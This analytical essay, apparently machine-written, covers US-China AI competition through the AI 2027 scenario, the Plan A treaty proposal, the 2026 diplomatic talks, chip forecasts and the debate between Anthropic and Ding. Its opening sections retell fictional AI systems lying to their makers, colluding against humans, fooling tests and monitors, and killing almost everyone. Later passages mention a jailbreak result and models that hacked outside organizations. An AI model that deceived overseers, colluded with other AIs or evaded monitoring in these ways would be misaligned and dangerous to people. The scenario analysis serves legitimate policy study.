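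By November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary understands that the United States could soon use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that the AIs themselves may be dangerous. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause development, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. A month later, according to the story, humans probably lose their last plausible chance of keeping control.

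China's own AI, DeepCent-2, becomes slightly superhuman in early 2028. It has goals its makers did not intend, and it recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and the generals on both sides give their AI more power.

In 2029 the governments sign a peace treaty that the AIs proposed. Both countries replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which serves the two AIs that designed it, although it is supposed to want America and China to flourish. International monitors watch the United States change its chips, but they are checking for the wrong thing. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

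### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the same committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. Outside researchers help catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company returns to a design whose reasoning people can read. Its first such model, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

DeepCent catches up in December 2027, but by then the President has merged America's leading AI companies, giving OpenBrain five times as much compute as its Chinese rival. Beijing again wants both sides to slow down. Diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, and engineers in both countries have been working on ways to verify a deal. The politicians do nothing, because neither government wants to appear to be giving in or trusts that the verification technology would detect cheating.

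DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same problem as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it needs a fix that works quickly without reducing performance much. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and Chinese leaders choose a method based on what the story calls "wishful thinking". By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI multiplies the pace of research by 200 and DeepCent's by 150. When asked for advice, the American AI describes three strategies: hold back, race, or make a deal, and the President chooses to race.

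At a summit in June, American diplomats warn the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably deceiving them. They offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights, but the Chinese think the offer is a trick. The Americans then propose tests that China can run itself. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it already controls security at the data centers where the tests take place.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches the American AI, Safer-4. It admits that it doesn't care about China and would help overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of the resources in space. The AIs make a secret treaty and write a separate peace treaty for the public. Consensus-1 appears again, this time to enforce both treaties. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. In 2030, protests spread across China, and the government's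 AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, then elections. Other countries join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control.

Humanity survives in this ending, but the American president knowingly signs a treaty designed to destroy the other signatory. A Chinese official who read this ending would have good reason to distrust any later American proposal for verified limits on AI.

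### Why only the American side gets to slow down

In AI 2027, an American vote decides which of the two endings happens, and only OpenBrain builds an AI that does what its makers want. Gyges objected to this, and many Chinese commenters on Zhihu complained that the story made their country the villain.

AI 2027 treats the race ending as the most plausible outcome. Its authors wrote that ending first, then wrote the slowdown by asking what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better of the two votes, but they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending or present the slowdown as a model to follow.

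In the plot, DeepCent lacks the expertise and spare compute to do the same. OpenBrain has about ten experienced alignment researchers in its secure project when the trouble starts, and soon brings in several dozen more, then hundreds. DeepCent has fewer than OpenBrain started with. OpenBrain can also risk losing its lead because the President can still give it other companies' chips. China merged its companies a year earlier, so it has no chips left in reserve.

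The point about compute follows from the scenario's other assumptions, including that China pools its chips. If China had not done so, it could have answered the American merger with one of its own. The point about expertise is weaker because, in the same story, Chinese researchers persuade the General Secretary that AI may be dangerous when OpenBrain's overseers have decided that things are probably fine. AI 2027 also gives little thought to what the Chinese AI wants. A note to the race ending says the details were left out because "it didn't seem important".

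Caution at DeepCent alone would not have changed much. If the company had slowed down while it was behind, the United States would have won sooner, and everyone's fate would still have depended on OpenBrain. It would be more useful to add a branch in which Washington accepts the treaty in November 2027.

Since publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project has become less sure that China is the rival that matters most. In that scenario, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind, so DeepCent is its closest pursuer. In the group's alternative scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. By the start of 2026, the group thought this fit the industry better. With American competitors that close, OpenBrain's leaders would be afraid to pause even if DeepCent did not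 exist.

### A treaty before superintelligence

*AI 2040: Plan A* moves the deal between the United States and China to a point when humans can still negotiate it. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for." Thomas Larsen told Axios that the world was otherwise heading for a "really scary status quo" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

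In *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the deal comes about after several alarming advances in the late 2020s convince Washington that it is losing control of AI. Its analysts warn that China will overtake America if America slows down alone, so the President proposes that the two countries regulate AI together.

China accepts the plan partly because its leaders share American worries that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and perhaps endangering everyone. They are also losing the AI race, so a tie that both sides enforce would be an improvement. Neither country has to give up growth, since the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

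The deal has three steps. First, the two governments take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them. Next, they locate existing chips using customer records and the power consumption of large data centers. Finally, they move nearly all of these chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. China does not need a national merger under this deal, and companies like DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic keep building models, but within a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time.

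| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the deal comes | 2029, after superintelligence | July 2028, after superintelligence | Around 2030, before superintelligence |
| Who works out the terms | The two countries' AIs | The two AIs, with the White House informed | The two governments |
| What each side checks | That the other has replaced its chips | That the other has replaced its chips | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
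| What happens in China | Nearly everyone dies | A coup ends Party rule | The government stays in power |

### How much could China hide?

Plan A assumes that each country cheats as much as it can. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent for a secret project, and calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. If China hid 1.5 percent of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted there, it would have 27,000, about 13 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. By 2030 the hidden stock would probably be much larger.

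The estimate of a decade depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3, the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months. If that continued and the secret project learned of every improvement, within about four years it could train any model that the country's entire stock of chips could have trained when the deal began. The project would still have too few chips to run many copies, so this would not yet be an intelligence explosion. But this possibility shows why Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic research.

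One commenter thought the plan did far too little of this and wanted to ban researchers from sharing their discoveries. The commenter suggested stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could use it in secret.

Finding 98.5 percent of the chips could also be harder than it sounds. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, more than a third of the chips the company had reportedly imported were missing. Customer records alone would therefore not be enough, though two governments working together could search far more thoroughly, and smuggled chips are easy to find if they sit in a large data center.

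Alexander wants the countries to finish their work within a decade or two, partly because treaties rarely last. He says the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years. The plan runs from around 2030 to 2040, about as long as its authors think a secret project would need, so there is little room for error.

### Would China agree?

A tie appeals to China only if its leaders think a short lag is dangerous, and Kyle Chan's account of Chinese policy suggests they may not think so. They might find it easier to tolerate being six months behind than to have American inspectors in their data centers. The best reply is that a short lag would become a huge technical gap during an intelligence explosion. But Chinese leaders would have to be convinced of this before the gap became dangerous, because the monitoring technology takes a year or two to build.

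Besides inspections, they would have to accept limits on AI-driven growth. If AI let the American economy grow 150 percent a year and China's 100 percent, the ratio between the two economies would shift about ninefold in America's favor after ten years, since (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ is about 9. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. Around 2040, governments give trustworthy AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, though human leaders still make day-to-day policy. The Communist Party might find this even harder to accept than foreign auditors.

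Alexander writes that America "makes only good choices" in the scenario, while all other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have a reason to. This is a sensible way to test the treaty, because a deal that works even if China cheats would also work if China complies. But the assumption hides the plan's weakest point, which is whether American politics would allow a deal. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the two countries fail to reach a deal because of politics, even though much of the technology is already under development. Plan A assumes away the American half of that problem and argues only that China would go along.

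It also leaves the initiative to Washington, as if China would never propose limits itself.

### What China has said and done

Chinese officials often talk about AI safety. Tsinghua University researchers, who have an interest in presenting their government favorably, wrote that Beijing had issued several policy documents on balancing innovation with safety and had repeatedly shown it was open to dialogue. In July 2026, China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). It also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, where Xi called for governments to take AI's risks seriously.

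The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests a selfish reason for this interest. An AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule, and the Party probably thinks an American company is more likely than a Chinese one to build such an AI. This is an outsider's guess, but it resembles the General Secretary's fear in the race ending and fits the warning in *Qiushi* about losing control of AI.

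In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked outside organizations. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. The leaders of the fictional company OpenBrain fear that any pause could hand the lead to China, but OpenAI and Anthropic paused briefly while Chinese rivals were some months behind.

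China also set conditions for talks. In a post around the start of September, its state broadcaster, CCTV, asked Washington to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition and to show that any rules would bind American companies, naming Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thought the second demand was easier to meet than it sounded. Washington had already taken Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for several weeks, and Illinois will require independent audits of leading developers from 2028.

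None of these Chinese statements offers to stop building more capable AI. They concede much less than the General Secretary does in *AI 2027*.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments had tried to discuss AI before. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* described as a mismatch. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to a new dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

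This time trade negotiators led the talks. An analysis from Fudan University predicted that they would concentrate on export controls and the governance of models. But according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent kept chip controls out of the discussion when he proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, at a meeting in Manhattan on September 20. That made agreement easier, but it also left out the subject that a treaty like Plan A depends on.

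Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides would hold regular exchanges on risks and benefits, with the next in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". But the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI".

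Bessent promised in November that the two countries would also compare methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), however, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

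Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting.

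Trump and Xi did agree on one principle. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. In the race ending, the AIs gain much of their power when generals give up this rule. But Bessent did not describe any way to check that either country was following the rule, and he added that American laboratories needed to stay ahead of China.

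*AI 2027* was therefore too pessimistic about whether the two governments would talk. In the story, China's first approaches come in August 2027 and fail, but the real governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel almost a year earlier than that. The scenario has been more accurate about limits on AI. Neither country has agreed to restrict its training runs or open its data centers to the other, and the American president is still the one who objects more loudly to new rules. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

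## How much depends on AI arriving soon

The race in *AI 2027* is over by the end of 2027, less than three years after the scenario came out. Chip factories that open in 2031 and power plants that start up in 2032 come too late to help DeepCent. *Why America Wins*, also by the AI Futures Project, accepts that China "will be in a strong position" if the intelligence explosion happens only in the 2030s.

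Extra time would let China use its advantage in building power plants and produce more of its own chips. If Washington kept enforcing its export controls as loosely as in 2025, China might make chips in large numbers in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. The group's forecasts for the American lead therefore ranged from almost no lead in 2030 to a strong one lasting beyond 2035.

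### How the authors' dates have moved

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted, more than two years later than in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The group had earlier thought that if Washington enforced its controls loosely, America would lose nearly all of its lead by 2030. Yet in *Introducing Plan A* China is still losing the race, which is one reason it accepts a deal. The two positions are consistent only if Washington enforces its controls better than the group expected in 2025, or if Chinese chipmakers progress more slowly than it expected.

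The group's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. They center on an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Rodriguez and Cox give the end of 2028 as Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research.

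The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains a simple model that shows how uncertain these dates are. It starts from how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it, and assumes that this speedup, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers were working twice as fast in mid-2026, that the speedup minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20:

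months remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives a date of spring 2028, but the starting speedup is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2, but thought the true figure was higher because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in its study. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, put their own speedup at about 4. With the rest of Kokotajlo's numbers unchanged, a speedup of 4 brings the date forward to the summer of 2027, and 1.04 pushes it back to early 2030.

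Another forecaster on the team gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows. So even someone who takes short timelines seriously can see a 40 percent chance that this milestone will not have arrived by January 2030. In that case, an intelligence explosion, which would come after the automated coder, would happen in the 2030s or later, if at all. The group thinks a date in the 2030s would favor China.

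The same update found that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. It counted the passage on China's awakening as more of a miss, because its authors thought they would probably have heard if Beijing had merged its AI projects. But if Chinese leaders respond to what AI can do, slower progress should delay their awakening too. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, an awakening due in mid-2026 would come around the end of 2026, so it is slightly too early to call that forecast wrong.

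### If the decisive year is 2027, 2030 or 2035

If a lead in AI becomes decisive in a particular year, perhaps because AI has taken over most AI research, China's position that year depends on several things that change at different speeds.

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | A few percent of Nvidia's output | Probably still three to four years behind | Possibly enough for independence, if export controls leak |
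| Electricity | Unlikely to limit the leading American company | A growing problem for American builders | Potentially a large Chinese advantage |
| Use of AI in the economy | Little time for companies to reorganize | Time for cars, phones and some factories | Time for much of the economy to adapt |
| China's best way to win | Steal a model | Get foreign chips | Build and use AI at home |

The 2030 case is the most disputed. Kokotajlo's group feared in 2025 that the American lead might almost disappear by then, but later evidence on hardware makes this unlikely unless China gets many foreign chips. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own machines until after 2030. Without them, SMIC could not print transistors more densely than a 5-nanometer process does, and TSMC would keep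 its twofold advantage in density.

More Chinese memory would help Huawei less than it seems. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, the 2028 advantages multiply to about 100, so Huawei's output would stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's if it used only Chinese memory.

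Official Chinese plans do not suggest a faster recovery. OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030* reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030, with some clusters of 100,000 chips or more. If the ministry is counting 16-bit arithmetic, the target equals about 10 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce more than twice that much computing power in 2026 alone. Officials may have set a target they expect to exceed, but China would have to exceed it many times over to catch up.

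China is also drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of AI data centers, with at least 80 percent of the technology from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Brookings puts the 2026 AI spending announced by four American companies at $650 billion. The supplier requirement is also a difficulty, because it makes the network depend on what Chinese factories can produce.

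A Chinese breakthrough in lithography could change the outlook for 2035. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Reuters report that China had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, partly from components of older ASML systems. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) found that the prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026, and that Chinese companies were making only about five of the older kind of lithography machine a year, compared with ASML's 130. In October, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) described China as promoting a breakthrough while remaining far behind ASML.

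Even if the prototype works by 2030, China would still have to build many reliable copies and install them in factories, which could plausibly happen by 2035. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that China's own planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, and that until then they hope to stay within a year or two of American models. With enough chips, China could make use of its skill at building power plants. But the United States would also have had years to build power plants, and the companies that supply its chips would have improved their technology too. A late arrival would therefore remove the main reason to expect China to lose, but it wouldn't be a strong reason to expect China to win.

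### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, puts the decisive period between these dates. Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028, in a form it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center." It thinks people will probably look back on 2026 as America's chance to take a clear lead.

Anthropic grants that China has talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but thinks the country lacks the computing power and capital to compete. Because experiments need chips, Anthropic expects a lead in compute to become a lead in algorithms, and to do so faster as AI takes over more of the research. It cites an estimate that stricter export controls could leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

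In the first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its controls and acts against distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and American cyber defenses improve. The lead gives democracies time to set rules for AI and Washington more leverage in negotiations with Beijing.

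In the second scenario, Washington keeps its current rules or loosens them. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China puts them to use faster across its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere. Huawei and Alibaba build data centers in poorer countries with older Chinese chips, which China can spare because its own companies are using American chips.

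The technical gap in the second scenario is close to the one that existed when Anthropic published. In May 2026 the company put American models "at least several months ahead". The bad outcome therefore occurs if that gap persists until AI is much more powerful, while the good outcome requires a change. Washington has since made part of that change with its November 2026 rule on remote access, which covers the overseas data centers that Anthropic wanted brought under control.

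Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing competition in four areas: the quality of models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and each country's political stability while the economy changes. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, model quality decides nearly everything. But Anthropic also calls model quality the most important of the four and insists that there is little time to act. That urgency makes sense only if a lead in 2028 keeps growing by itself, so in practice Anthropic's paper depends on AI arriving soon almost as much as *AI 2027* does.

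It also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because close competition from Chinese companies would pressure companies in both countries to release models without enough testing. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

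Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells access to Claude, and Chinese developers offer cheaper competitors, some of them free to download. Tighter chip controls would slow these competitors, action against distillation would protect Claude, and government support for exports of American AI could bring Anthropic customers. Other companies have made similar arguments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, greeted Donald Trump's inauguration with a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War". Nvidia has the opposite interest and has lobbied to sell more chips to China.

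An interest of this kind doesn't make a claim false, and some of Anthropic's claims are easy to check. It wrote that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which agrees with Epoch AI's later estimate. Its view that Chinese companies keep up mainly by using distillation and evading the controls has much weaker support.

### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compared Anthropic's certainty to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions he thought the company had not justified.

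Ding first questioned the date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a forerunner of the paper in January 2025, also with two scenarios. Amodei then expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027. Ding asked why the year was now 2028, and joked that AGI had been two years away since he began working on AI governance in 2017. The joke is a little unfair to the paper, since AI that arrives in 2027 will also "have arrived" by 2028. But the two-year window is not an established fact, and Anthropic gives little argument for it beyond the recent pace of progress.

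Ding's most important objection is that even after a powerful model exists, AI will spread slowly, because it is a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use in many ways. He was replying to Anthropic's claim that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, a government can deploy it in "weeks, not years." Ding had studied more than ten general-purpose technologies for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Armed forces took decades to electrify, and electricity affected them mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through eye-catching weapons.

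Anthropic based its claim about weeks on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding thinks commentators have exaggerated AI's role in the drones used there. The example is also narrow, because an army that is already fighting can quickly update the software on a drone it owns but needs much longer to train units, change its supply system and buy equipment designed around AI.

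Ding also rejected the idea that China would make better use of AI if its models were nearly as good as American ones. Amodei had argued in the 2025 essay that even with equally good models, China could direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses. Ding points out that although China has large cloud computing companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Chinese businesses as a whole have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. He thinks the American military probably leads the world in using private companies' cloud services. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technologies, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry.

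Cloud adoption is a sensible proxy for AI adoption, since most businesses reach large models through the cloud. But it might miss Chinese companies that don't use the cloud and instead install open-weight models on their own machines.

Ding was briefer about the other four assumptions:

- Anthropic offers only two futures, one led by democracies and one by authoritarians. Ding thinks that strong Chinese AI would not necessarily spread repression abroad, just as the internet did not necessarily spread democracy. The two countries' products also overlap, and the American company Perplexity lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.
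- If a Chinese company had built a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the Party would have had it first. Ding sees some truth in this, because Chinese rules may require companies to report software flaws to the government, but he finds the rules unclear about who must report what.
- Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Ding questions whether Anthropic should be the one to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations about pirated books. That is a criticism of Anthropic and leaves the claim itself untouched.
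- A close race discourages safety. Ding cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors increases the danger when their capabilities are low but can reduce it when they are high.

*AI 2027* also gives a reason to doubt that a lead improves safety. In its race ending, OpenBrain is three months ahead when China offers a treaty, and OpenBrain's leaders use the lead as an argument against stopping. A company with a lead can slow down at less risk, but its leaders may still not want to.

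For Ding, the date matters because it affects whether export controls are wise. If AI decides the balance of power by 2028, controls that slow China now are very valuable, whatever they lead to later. If its main effects come in ten years or more, Washington also has to consider that the controls might push China to build a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict. Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard, gives this concern some support in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, where he says that Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from less than 10 percent before the 2022 controls to nearly 50 percent three years later.

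That figure overstates the industry's progress, because Chinese suppliers gained share partly because the controls kept foreign chips out. Anthropic adds that Beijing started its big chip programs years before the controls, and Alexander doubts that China would give up on making its own chips. They are probably right that China would have tried anyway. Ding's argument requires only the weaker claim that China is now trying harder and that Chinese companies have become more willing to buy Chinese chips, which Chen's numbers support.

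### Whether China is good at using AI

Many other specialists think adoption is what China does best. Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School argue that leadership in language models does not automatically put AI into factories. Factory adoption requires local governments that follow central guidance, state-backed investors, and manufacturers willing to try out robots and AI agents, all of which China has. UBTECH, Unitree and other Chinese companies are racing to mass-produce humanoid robots. Several have made more than 1,000, and their customers include carmakers such as BYD and Geely.

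Brookings likewise points to Chinese cars with voice assistants, expanding robotaxi services, and a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate apps by itself. It notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Although he co-wrote *AI 2027*, Alexander agrees that China is most likely to win in applications, especially those involving hardware. He thinks its government can override worries about lost jobs and intellectual property. According to Chen, migrant workers usually lack official residency in the cities where they work, so local officials face little political pressure when AI replaces them.

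These accounts conflict with Ding's less than they seem to, because they cover different things. BYD can put an assistant into every new car it sells without its customers having to reorganize anything. Ding's cloud figure covers ordinary businesses, including many that would have to change how they keep records and divide up work before AI could help them much. China could easily lead in robots and AI phones while its small companies, hospitals and offices lag behind American ones. Even the phones have met obstacles, since major apps such as WeChat have restricted access by the phones' assistants.

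If Ding is right about how technology creates power, ordinary businesses matter more. But AI might be most valuable in manufacturing, where China already has the factories and suppliers. Nobody has the evidence to settle this yet. The Chinese government's AI Plus targets could support either side, as a sign of commitment or as an admission that companies were not adopting AI quickly enough on their own.

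China would need time to benefit from an advantage in robotics, which would matter little in 2027 but might matter a lot in 2035. Chen says humanoid robots still lack dexterous hands and models that understand the physical world, and he discusses what China might gain if engineers solve these problems in the next five to ten years. He also thinks better models may be the most important influence on adoption.

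### Fast progress in AI companies and slower use elsewhere

A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that he hardly considered that AI might rapidly improve itself. Ding does raise the possibility, and responds by describing an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. They had to change how they worked, spending their time designing tasks and checks for AI agents, and for a while they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI-written code. Ding asks how long a whole economy or army would need to make changes like these.

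The question is a good one to ask about armies, but the experiment also shows how quickly an AI company can adapt. OpenAI's engineers reorganized their work within a single project. An intelligence explosion would need only a few such companies to use AI well in their own research, and their staff understand the technology better than almost anyone. Hospitals and factories could take decades to adopt AI without slowing the explosion.

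Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies are adapting fast. The speedup that Anthropic's employees reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The employees probably exaggerate, as METR's much lower figures suggest, but a constant tendency to exaggerate would not explain such a steep rise. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, on tasks with checkable answers. A forecast that has come true at 70 to 90 percent of its predicted speed is also quite different from one whose predicted date keeps being pushed back. Ding's skepticism looks too strong on the pace of AI research itself.

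His case is stronger for what happens outside the laboratories, although AI use there is also growing quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, though the group expects this to slow. Electricity never gained customers that fast. But revenue measures only what companies buy, and a company can buy AI in an afternoon and still take years to reorganize around it.

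How soon a new AI ability matters also depends on its use. Finding software flaws is the clearest case of an ability that could matter within "weeks". According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. A hostile government could presumably search for flaws just as fast. Ding sees the Firefox results as evidence that many of the browser's defenses were already fairly strong, and he doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. A new fighter aircraft or a factory full of robots would take longer, because someone has to build it, test it and train people to work with it.

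Alexander answers that superintelligence would make such delays unimportant. He argues that if American AI reached that level while Chinese AI was still a year or two short of it, China's advantage in robots and drones would no longer look so impressive. He may be right if the AI could design weapons and run factories far better than people can. But it would still have to work through existing factories at first, and China has more of those. An American software lead of a few months might therefore be too short to produce much hardware, though two years might be enough.

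Slow adoption therefore protects China only if AI does not begin improving itself quickly. If it does, a Chinese company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot could automate its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy. But the company would need a great many chips, and Epoch AI projects that Chinese chipmakers could not supply nearly enough before 2030.
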